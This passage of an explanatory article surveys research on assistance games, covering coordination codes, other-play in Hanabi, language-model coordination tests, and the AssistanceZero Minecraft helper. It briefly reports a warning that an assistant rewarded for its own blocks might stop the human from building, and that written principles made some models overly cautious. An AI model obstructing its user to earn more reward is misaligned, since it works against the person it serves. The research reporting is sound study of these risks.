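| First and second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | **1** |
| First and third | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.83 |

A greedy planner first picks the third box, which covers the most tools, and then adds the box that covers the most of the remaining tools. Either of the other two boxes adds only one tool, so the planner ends up with five tools.

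A pair that takes turns improving its policies can also get stuck there. Suppose the assistant brings the third box after one knock and the first after two, and the human knocks once for tools 2 to 5 and twice for tools 1 and 6. Neither can do better by changing only its own policy. The human can't get tool 6 because neither box in use holds it, and after two knocks the assistant would be right half the time with either the first or the second box.

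The human could change signals without losing anything by knocking twice for tools 1, 2 and 3 and once for 4, 5 and 6. The assistant would then gain by bringing the second box after one knock, and the pair would earn 1. Whether the pair reaches this outcome depends on how the human chooses between equally good signals.

### Why a better guarantee is NP-hard

The toolbox game is an example of maximum coverage, a standard problem in which someone has to choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how to turn any such problem into an assistance game:

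- Each element becomes a goal, and all goals are equally likely.
- Each set becomes an action for the assistant, which earns 1 if the set contains the goal.
- The human has k actions, which don't affect the reward directly.

Any choice of k sets gives a pair of policies whose expected reward is the fraction of elements covered. Conversely, any policy for the assistant picks out at most k sets, and the expected reward can't exceed the fraction those sets cover, whatever the human's policy. Randomizing doesn't help the assistant, because for any human policy it has a best reply that makes a fixed choice for each signal. That reply is easy to compute.

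In 1998 Feige proved that maximum coverage is hard even to approximate. It is NP-hard to tell collections in which some k sets cover everything from collections in which no k sets cover more than a fraction only slightly above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. An algorithm that guaranteed, say, 70% of the best reward in every assistance game could tell them apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm can offer that guarantee unless P = NP.

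The limit for learning over many rounds depends on the slightly stronger assumption that NP differs from RP. RP contains the problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time without ever wrongly answering "yes", and with at least a fixed probability of answering "yes" when that is correct. To prove the limit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues run the learner on goals drawn at random from a coverage problem and calculate the expected reward of the policies it uses in each round. If k sets cover everything, a learner that beat the limit would have a reasonable chance of using a pair of policies good enough to reveal this. No such pair exists if no k sets come close to covering everything.

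### How an algorithm can reach 63%

An algorithm can reach 63% because signals have diminishing returns. In the toolbox game, the first box adds three tools when the assistant uses no other box, but only one when it already uses the third. A function with diminishing returns is called submodular, meaning that adding something to a collection never helps more than adding it to part of that collection.

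Diminishing returns limit how badly the greedy method can do. Suppose the best k boxes cover b tools, and the greedy planner has covered c so far.

1. The best k boxes would together add at least b − c tools, so at least one of them would add (b − c)/k or more.
2. The greedy planner picks the box that adds the most, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap.
3. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times b. This is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of b.

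With two signals, the greedy planner always gets at least 75% of the best reward. In the toolbox game, it gets 83%.

The method is less reliable when the human's actions also affect the reward. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, x and y. Action 2 achieves x whatever the assistant does, while action 1 achieves x or y depending on the assistant's response. A greedy planner might first choose the response to action 1 that achieves x. Neither action then achieves y, so the pair gets half the expected reward it could have had.

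Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this with a method that postpones firm choices. They describe an assistant policy as a set of action pairs, one for each human action. For a given goal, the policy's value is the reward of the best pair in the set, because the human will choose that pair. This value is submodular, since a new pair adds only the amount by which its reward exceeds that of the best pair already in the set.

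The planner first lets the policy be fractional. For example, it might put a weight of 0.7 on one response to a human action and 0.3 on another. If rewards are 0 or 1, a goal's score is the total weight of the action pairs that achieve it, capped at 1. The average score is concave, so the planner can find its maximum efficiently, without getting stuck at a poor solution. Ordinary policies are a special case of fractional ones, so this maximum is at least as high as the best possible reward.

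The planner then has to turn the fractions into an ordinary policy, most simply by drawing one response at random for each human action, using the fractions as probabilities. The worst case is a goal with a score of 1 spread evenly over all M human actions. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − 1/M, so they all miss with probability (1 − 1/M)^M. That is 25% for two actions, about 35% for ten, and never more than 37%. On average, the resulting policy therefore earns at least 63% of each goal's score. The argument extends to rewards between 0 and 1 by dividing each reward into thin layers that the pair either earns or doesn't.

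A guarantee of 63% of the best reward can still allow a poor result. The guarantee requires rewards that are never negative, so we add 0.2 to every reward in the A-or-B game. The best pair then earns 1.1 on average, and a pair that never communicates earns 0.7, about 64% of the best. An algorithm could therefore meet the guarantee without finding a code.

### When the human can name the action

With three signals, the toolbox game is easy to solve. The human knocks once, twice or three times to indicate the box, and the assistant brings it. The same method works in any one-round game where signaling carries no penalty and there are at least as many signals as actions the assistant can take. For each goal, the planner looks up the best action and has the human signal it, so the pair gets as much reward as if the assistant knew the goal.

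The problem is also easier when there are very few signals. With two signals and 1,000 assistant actions, the assistant has a million possible policies, and a computer can check them all. With 20 signals, it has 10^60. The hard games have too many signals for a planner to check every policy, but not enough for the human to have a separate signal for each action.

The signals must also carry no penalty. Suppose the human could knock up to twenty times, but knocking more than twice carried a penalty larger than the reward for getting the right tool. The human would never knock more than twice, so the planner would face the original problem with two signals.

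Speech gives the human many signals that take little effort to send, so a human who can ask for the second box avoids the problem. Speech helps less when the assistant has a vast number of possible actions. If its job is to write a letter, every possible letter is a separate action, and the human would have to dictate a letter to name it. A short request can distinguish only a tiny fraction of the possible letters, so the human again has too few signals. Even an algorithm that ran in time polynomial in the number of actions would be too slow, because there are far too many letters to list.

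## Reaching the best pair when nobody programs both parties

Even if a planner can compute the best joint policy, the human and the assistant may not reach it. Nobody can program a person to follow their part of the policy. Several conventions may also be equally good, as in the A-or-B game, and the two may never have had a chance to agree on one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede this in the paper that introduced the assistance game, where they say that an assistant in the real world "must account for coordination problems and strategic uncertainty" and refer readers to Boutilier (1999). Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) explain in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Boutilier's players choose at random among the optimal actions until they happen to match. Two parties choosing between two codes would need two attempts on average. This method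 works if they meet repeatedly, can both see when they have failed, and can tolerate the failures.

### Agreeing on a method instead of a code

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, look for a training method that achieves zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner one has never met. For example, several firms might build self-driving cars that have to coordinate the first time they meet on the road. The firms can agree in advance on a general method for training their cars, but not on what the cars will do in each situation.

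Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers match a tenth of the time. Now suppose matching on one of the levers earns only 0.9. In self-play, the usual training method, an agent practices with a copy of itself, which leads it to settle on one of the nine levers worth 1. Two agents that trained separately then match a ninth of the time and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both chose the 0.9 lever, which is the only one they can both single out.

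Other-play is a training method that finds this lever. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabeling the states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers worth 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂, self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximizes

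E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. In other words, each agent practices with a partner that may have relabeled the game. An agent that always pulls the same lever worth 1 will usually miss such a partner, but one that pulls the 0.9 lever never will.

In the A-or-B game, other-play selects silence. Swapping A and B turns one code into the other, so using a code with a relabeled partner is no better than choosing a code by coin toss, which scores lower than silence. Other-play protects the pair from a mismatch but doesn't get them to 0.9.

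### Other-play in a card game

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give a limited number of hints about color and rank. Swapping the colors leaves the game unchanged, so in other-play each agent trained with partners that might have relabeled the colors. For each training method, they trained 12 agents with different network designs and random starting points. Some agents also had the extra task of predicting whether each of their cards was playable.

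| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had developed private codes. One agent used a hint about a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play discourages codes that depend on a particular color, but agents can still learn codes that treat all colors alike. One other-play agent used any color hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colors are relabeled.

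A human player hasn't trained with other-play, so Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons using the same deck, the other-play agent did better in 15 cases, tied in 2 and did worse in 3. Hu and colleagues call these results preliminary. The 15.75 average was still well below the 22.07 that other-play agents scored with one another.

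### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best method designers can agree on if they have no shared labels for the game. Treutlein and colleagues found that this argument assumes only one policy is best under other-play, and gave a small game in which two policies are equally good.

Two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other did, and then pull again. They earn 1 each time they match and lose 1 each time they don't. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating the lever they just pulled or both switching to the other one, but these two rules are equally good. If they don't match, they choose at random again.

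If both players repeat or both switch, they earn 0.5 on average. If one repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and they earn −0.5. In the experiments, other-play learned each rule about equally often, so two separately trained agents would earn about 0 on average. Treutlein and colleagues suggest a similar problem may explain why the basic other-play agents in Hanabi scored over 8 points less with separately trained partners.

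Treutlein and colleagues fixed the problem with a shared tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with the same randomly generated neural network, and keeps the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that this method is optimal for designers who share no labels. But they consider it unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary network could just as well have agreed on an arbitrary code.

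In some games, no way of breaking the tie would help. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which, after a mismatch, the best policies under other-play have one particular player switch levers while the other keeps the same lever. The choice of player seems arbitrary, so it would be more sensible for both to choose at random again. This is not optimal under other-play, because it earns less when both players have the same rule. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

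### Later training methods

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether other-play depends on such details. They wrote 22 versions of the training program for the cooperative game Yokai and dropped the 11 whose agents played poorly even with their training partners. Agents from the remaining versions scored 4.89 on average with separately trained agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from other versions. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one game, and versions written by one team may differ less than programs written by rival firms.

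Other researchers have looked for methods that don't need a list of symmetries. Off-belief learning trains each agent to interpret past moves as if its partner had made them at random, so the agent can't rely on a private code. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that a simpler change, giving agents a larger bonus for behaving randomly during training, works even better in two-player Hanabi. This slightly lowers their scores with their training partners but brings their scores with partners they didn't train with almost up to the same level. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that trained only by self-play and still did as well with separately trained copies as with its own partner.

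All these tests pair agents trained by the same method, whereas a person using an assistant has learned to communicate in other ways.

### What the labels suggest

Other-play ignores labels, but people often use them to coordinate. If two friends lose each other in New York, they may both head for a famous landmark. An assistant that understands language might find a shared code in the same way.

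Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal without penalty by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can take a penalty of 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Either player can also end the game early for a small reward.

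Removing the wall guarantees a payoff of 5. If Bob always guesses and reads the light correctly with probability m, signaling earns 20m − 10 on average, so it is better only if m is above 0.75. Strangers with two equally good codes to choose from have no reason to expect m to be that high.

The models often signaled anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on usually means "cat", while GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases when it wasn't told who its partner was, but in only about 5% when told that its partner was an identical copy. With the copy, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Most of the models tested were about a year old by then. More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models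 almost always removed the wall, and a newer GPT model did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

Labels did help in a similar game where the options were letters and numbers. Almost all models writing programs for both players paired A with 1 and C with 2, and so earned more than an agent that ignored the labels could. But alphabetical order is an unreliable guide because it can change between languages. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

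Hayler and colleagues also told the models, in a short set of written principles, to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equally good one. The models then consistently removed the wall. The principles reduced GPT-5.2's failures in five of nine games, but they also made the models too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a code as they played. Hayler and colleagues accept this because they think excessive caution does less harm than false confidence in a shared code.

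### Is the human teaching?

Even if a task suggests a natural code, the assistant has to judge whether the human is using it. Milli and Dragan compared two kinds of human and two kinds of robot. A literal human just does the task, and a literal robot assumes the human is doing so. A teaching human chooses actions to inform a literal robot, and a teaching-aware robot assumes the human is teaching.

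Suppose a robot considers it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden. A literal human who is happy with people on the grass takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teaching human who is happy with it always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is still a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, while a teaching-aware robot concludes that it is certainly forbidden. If the human was literal, the teaching-aware robot has ruled out something that may well be true, but if the human was teaching, the literal robot is only less certain than it could be.

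Milli and Dragan proved that the same asymmetry holds in every game with a shared reward. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and teaching humans, R₀ and R₁ the literal and teaching-aware robots, and U the expected reward.

1. R₁ is the best reply to H₁, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. A teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. R₀ is the best reply to H₀, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

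An assistant that wrongly assumes the human is teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes the human is literal. The proof holds for any teacher who does at least as well as a literal human would, even an imperfect one.

Each robot then had to work out from the colored-tile data which of eight possible sets of colors was safe. As the theorem predicts, the teaching-aware robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the teaching-aware robot with teachers, although that difference was not statistically significant.

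One reason is that many of these people taught only some of the time. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the teaching-aware robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching-aware robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

A model that predicts people's behavior better would not necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan give an example with two goals and three actions, in which one model of the human makes the observed actions four times as likely as another does, yet is worse at inferring the goals. The more predictive model matches how often people with each goal chose each action. But both models assume that the goals are equally common, although one came up twice as often in the data. The less predictive model's error about behavior happens to compensate for that mistake.

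### Learning a code together

A pair that works together many times can learn from its mistakes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the one-round game repeated T times, with a new goal in each round and rewards between 0 and 1. After acting, the assistant learns the pair's reward, but not the goal or what reward another response would have earned.

They measure the pair's performance by its assistance regret. If h_t and g_t are the policies the human and the assistant use in round t, and θ_t is the goal, the regret is

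α · max over (h, g) of Σ r(h, g; θ_t) − Σ r(h_t, g_t; θ_t).

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all T rounds, and the second is what the two parties actually earned. The factor α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. For example, if the best fixed pair would have earned 800, the benchmark is 63% of that, or about 506, and parties that earned 450 have a regret of about 56. The parties are learning successfully if their regret grows more slowly than T, because their average regret per round then shrinks toward zero.

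The human simulates a planner that chooses a pair of policies in each round from all the past goals, and then follows the human's half. The assistant doesn't know the other half, so it learns from the rewards. The regret therefore has two parts:

- how far the planner's pairs fall short of the benchmark
- how much the pair loses because the assistant isn't using the planner's policy for it

The second part depends on how often the human's policy changes. While that policy stays the same, the assistant can learn the best response to each human action by trial and error. When the policy changes, some of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong. The human should therefore change policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

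Ananthakrishnan and colleagues designed an algorithm for each side. The human's planner reuses the same random numbers each time it converts a fractional policy to an ordinary one, so the human's policy doesn't change unless the fractional one does. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each human action, one that can handle occasional changes in the best response. The assistant needs only a list of its available actions and the reward from each round.

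### With and without a shared code

The planner changes policy about √T times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The assistant's loss from p changes grows like √(Tp), so setting p to √T gives a regret of about T^(3/4).

The pair can do better if the human can announce each change. Before play begins, they agree on a random string of human actions that means "new policy coming", and on a code for describing assistant policies. With 10 actions on each side and 10,000 rounds, the string has 8 actions and the description has 10. The human spends 18 rounds on each announcement, ignoring the current goals, and the assistant then doesn't have to relearn anything. The chance that the string ever comes up by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.

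Each change now has a nearly fixed penalty, so regret grows like T^(1/2). No method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The table compares how fast the average regret per round shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Without a shared code | With a shared code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Without a shared code, the guarantee also grows with the number of actions. If each side has 10 actions, it is about 100 times the figures in the table, even ignoring logarithmic factors. Because rewards never exceed 1, this guarantee is uninformative until the pair has played about 100 million rounds, compared with tens of thousands when they share a code. The algorithms may do much better than their guarantees, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser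 than necessary.

### Goals that depend on past play

These guarantees hold only if the sequence of goals is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show what can go wrong if an opponent chooses each goal after seeing how the pair has played. The opponent knows how likely each party is to use each policy, but not which policies the parties will draw in the current round.

Suppose there are four goals and three signals, and the pair earns 1 in each round where the assistant names the goal. At least one goal must come up in no more than a quarter of the rounds. In hindsight, a fixed pair of policies that ignored that goal and used one signal for each of the others would have earned an average of at least ¾ per round.

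The opponent can always find a goal that the pair will get right at most half the time:

1. Suppose the pair would get each of the first three goals right more than half the time.
2. For each of these goals, there must then be a signal that makes the assistant name it with a probability above ½.
3. One signal can't do this for two goals, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1. The three goals therefore take up all three signals.
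4. Whatever signal the human sends for the fourth goal, the assistant names that goal with a probability below ½. The opponent chooses the fourth goal.

The pair earns at most ½ per round on average, so it falls short of the best fixed pair by at least ¼ per round, however long it plays. With five goals and four signals, the pair cannot earn even 63% of the best reward, because 63% of ⅘ is slightly more than ½.

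The argument requires the human and the assistant to make their random choices independently. If they shared a random draw that the opponent couldn't see, they could use it to choose one of the four goals to ignore. They would then get any goal right three-quarters of the time, and the shortfall would disappear. The shortfall is therefore a failure of coordination, and more computation would not prevent it.

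A user's goals can depend on past play, even though the user isn't an opponent. For example, someone may stop asking for the jobs an assistant does well and bring it only those it gets wrong.

### Could a person run the human's algorithm?

No one could run the human's algorithm in their head. It requires a record of every past goal and the reward for every combination of actions. With 10 actions on each side, it also requires drawing random points from a 100-dimensional space. The person would have to keep following the planner's policy even while the assistant was plainly misreading it, when most people would try something else.

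Software could do the calculations and tell the person what to do. But the person would have to enter their goal in every round, and someone who can tell the software what they want can usually tell the assistant directly.

A person could more easily follow the general advice to change habits rarely. The assistant's algorithm doesn't depend on where the human's policy comes from, so it would gradually learn the best response to a steady habit. The resulting pair of policies may still be much worse than the best joint policy, as it is when the human in the A-or-B game always plays action 1.

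## What this means for building assistance games

A designer who can't compute or reach the best joint policy can change the assistance game or accept a good enough solution. The table compares six ways to do this, and designers can combine them.

| Design choice | What it buys | What it gives up | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a model of the human | A problem with one decision-maker | Policies the human would have to learn | The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues |
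| Add questions and statements | Less need to signal through worse actions | The human's time and attention | The channel theorems of Emmons and colleagues |
| Have the human give reasons | Nested information | Effort, and reasons people can't state | Ho and Chu's reduction to a static team |
| Give the human more signals | An easier computation | More codes that the two could confuse | The one-round procedure of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
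| Agree on a code in advance | A way to reach one optimum, and faster learning | Users who have learned a different code | The faster learning rate of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues |
| Accept an approximate solution | A feasible computation | Up to 37% of the best reward in the worst case | The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues |

### Fixing a model of the human

With a fixed model of the human, the assistant only has to find its best reply to that model, so the two parties don't have to agree on a code. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes the general two-agent problem as computationally infeasible and notes that existing frameworks avoid this problem by assuming some structure, such as a known human policy.

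AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant built by Laidlaw and colleagues, takes this approach. The building site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and each is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions. Only the human sees the design of the house.

Each correct placement or removal gives the pair a reward of 1, and each wrong one gives −1. If the assistant thinks there is a 0.8 probability that a stone block belongs in a spot, placing one there gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability is below one half, the assistant should wait. The assistant can therefore help before it knows the whole design, for example by digging out the foundation once the human has marked the outline.

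### How the human model is made

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the design. They then compared three kinds of human model:

- Reward-maximizing models learn to build the house as efficiently as possible.
- Imitation models learn to predict what the recorded players did next.
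- Models made with a method called piKL search for actions that advance the house, but favor those an imitation model considers likely.

The table compares the main versions with real people. The prediction error measures how badly a model predicts people who are building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
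| Reward-maximizing (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. The imitation model predicted people's actions best but built too slowly, apparently because its small errors accumulated. The piKL model came close to real people on both speed and choice of actions.

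Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with reward-maximizing models did worst, and those trained with piKL models did best overall. This matters for assistance games in general because much of the theory assumes a human who maximizes reward, perhaps with some random error.

### Combining predictions with search

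The first assistant was trained with PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error, and it built none of the house. The shared reward also depended on what the human did, so the assistant got little information about which of its own actions had helped. Most of its early blocks were wrong, and it learned to place almost none.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding an incentive to place correct ones, raised the share of the house it built to about 7%. But this reward gives the assistant a different goal from the human's. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might stop the human from building so that it can place more blocks itself.

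AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with search. It separates predicting the design from deciding what to build.

1. The network takes in the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next.
2. The search tries an action for the assistant, draws a human action from the predictions and works out how the site would change. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted designs.
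3. The search repeats this to look further ahead. Where it stops, it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
4. After a batch of play, training adjusts the network to match the actions the search favored, the rewards the pair earned, the true designs and what the human did.

With an imitation-based human, this raised the assistant's share of the house to about 27%. Turning off the search after training did not change this share, so the network had already learned what it could from the search. The assistant needed memory because it has to work out the design from many human actions, and a version without memory did not help.

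### Results with simulated and real people

For their main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL human and two rival assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicted the human's next actions and carried them out when it was confident, like a code-completion tool. The other started from the same predictor, then learned to imitate the experienced helper from the recorded sessions.

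| Assistant | House built by the assistant | Blocks the human placed or broke |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 |
| Prediction, then imitation of a helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

In a later study, sixteen people each built a house once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied to balance out the effect of practice. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

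Participants liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This behavior, which the developers had not programmed, follows from treating the person's actions as evidence about what they want to build.

### A human who adapts

The human model reacts to what the assistant builds, but its policy stays fixed while the assistant learns. Real people could learn how the assistant interprets them and change what they do. For example, a builder might place one sample block at each corner to show what the walls should be made of. If the human model never does this, the assistant has no reason to learn what it means. Gori and colleagues similarly point out that modeling assistance as a single-agent problem removes the chance to adapt to strategic users.

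If a designer records people using the finished assistant, updates the human model and retrains the assistant, they are improving one policy at a time, and the process can stop at a person-by-person optimum. In the A-or-B game, if people always play action 1, the updated model would too. The assistant's best reply would still earn 0.5, and the next round of recordings would look the same.

Fixed models can also be wrong about what people know. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) considers a human who is still finding out which options they like by trying them. In its simulations, an assistant that modeled this learning correctly helped all four kinds of imperfect learner tested. An assistant that assumed the human already knew what they liked and only made occasional mistakes could do worse than no assistant, because it would treat an early experiment as a settled preference.

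One remedy is for the assistant to learn the human's habits during the task. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes an assistant that gives advice while inferring both what the human wants and how their decisions are biased. This makes the model more flexible, but a designer still has to specify which biases are possible.

More recent work uses language models to interpret what people do. *MindZero* (2026) trained a small language model to infer people's mental states from their behavior and used it to guide a household helper. In a small study of 12 people, participants were 19.7% faster with the helper than alone (standard error 6.3 percentage points), but only 2.6% faster when the helper used the same model before training.

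### Adding questions and statements

Emmons and colleagues proved that a communication channel that doesn't reduce reward can remove the need for interference and for signals that sacrifice reward. Ordinary language also has meanings that the human and the assistant already share.

A human who tries to save effort may still need a convention. Suppose the human in the A-or-B game can say which item they want, but speaking reduces the pair's reward by 0.3. If the human always speaks, the pair earns 0.7 and needs no other agreement. If the human speaks only when they want B, and the assistant delivers A unless told otherwise, the pair earns 0.85 on average. But if the assistant delivers B by default, it gets the item wrong whenever the human is silent, and the average falls to 0.35. If the two are strangers and the assistant picks its default by coin toss, they average 0.6, which is less than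 they would earn if the human always spoke.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an assistant should ask a clarifying question. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which messages are actions, and uses a fixed model of the user. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

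Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The right response gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and asking a question first reduces the reward by 0.1. The expected reward is 0.7 for acting at once and 0.9 for asking first, so the assistant should ask. Now suppose the user can correct a wrong response, which also reduces the reward by 0.1. The expected reward for acting at once is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97, so the assistant should act and wait for any correction. If a wrong response does damage of more than about 0.23 before the user can correct it, asking first is better again.

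Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. The researchers have not yet tested it with real users.

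Language models don't reliably learn when to ask questions just by getting better at the tasks. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) gave models vague requests such as "I need something to keep him busy", by which the user meant a toy excavator. After talking to a simulated user, the model had to pick the intended task from 15 candidates. Fourteen models averaged between 22% and 32% across three kinds of task, while people reached 48%.

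On the shopping tasks, the same models scored between 81% and 88% when they had the full instructions. Some, including GPT-5.4, usually stopped after one or two turns. These scores may understate what current assistants can do, because Dai and colleagues used the lowest available reasoning settings and newer models have come out since. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested one model at several reasoning levels, and it asked very few questions at the higher levels.

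Training with simulated users can carry over to real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants answered 2.8 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the original one. With the trained assistant, the results were also closer to a reference image and rounds were about a minute and a half shorter, but the conversations were about 72 words longer.

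### Exchanging predictions

When both parties have private information, they can also exchange predictions. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), a model and a human take turns predicting the same outcome, each responding to the other's last prediction. Classical agreement results assume that both are perfect Bayesian reasoners, which is unrealistic for people and requires a lot of computation from machines.

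The protocol replaces this assumption with a weaker one called conversation calibration. For example, on days when the human says 40% and the model replies 60%, the event should happen about 60% of the time. If both parties meet this condition, they soon come close to agreement on most days, and longer conversations yield larger gains in accuracy. An efficient algorithm can make the model meet its half of the condition with any partner, but the protocol still has to assume that the human meets the other half.

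The human and the assistant don't need to invent a code, because the record of outcomes gives their predictions meaning. But agreeing doesn't mean they have shared everything they know. Suppose a delivery will be on time if the supplier and the courier use the same depot, and late otherwise. The human knows the supplier's depot, the assistant knows the courier's, and each of the two possible depots is equally likely. Both predict 50% and agree at once, although they could be certain if they told each other which depot they knew.

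Predictions are more useful for judging whether a plan will work than for conveying what the human wants. In the file-deletion game, both parties have evidence about whether the code will run well, so each has something to tell the other, but in the A-or-B game the human already knows the answer and can say it.

### Giving the reasons behind an action

If the human moves a meeting to Friday and explains why, the assistant can better judge whether to rebook the train. Once the assistant knows everything that guided the human's action, the information is partially nested and Ho and Chu's reduction applies.

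The explanation has to be complete and arrive before the assistant acts. Suppose the human says "The client is away on Thursday" but also chose the day partly because they would like to arrive the evening before. The partial reason helps, but the structure is still nonclassical. A full explanation that arrives after the assistant has rebooked the train doesn't help with that decision. Some reasons are also hard to put into words.

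The computation can still be hard when the information is nested, as in the map-coloring game. The design works best when only the human has private information and can reveal all of it. If the assistant also has private information, and its actions affect what the human sees later, it has to give its own reasons too.

### Giving the human more signals

Extra free signals can make a one-round game easier to solve, but they make the solution harder to reach if they have no obvious meaning. With ten wants and ten unlabeled buttons, there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, perfect codes. If the human and the assistant each choose a code at random, they get only one delivery in ten right on average. Labeling each button with an item's name solves this problem.

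More signals also mean more to learn. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a regret guarantee whose main term grows with the number of human actions to the power 5/4. If the human and assistant have no shared code, doubling the number of buttons therefore makes the guarantee about 2.4 times weaker.

Sometimes the labels come from the task itself. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's procedure uses the behavior of a human working alone as a focal point, an option that stands out to both parties. If one action is the best signal for several goals, it only narrows down which goal the human has. They leave the method for telling the remaining goals apart over several steps to future work.

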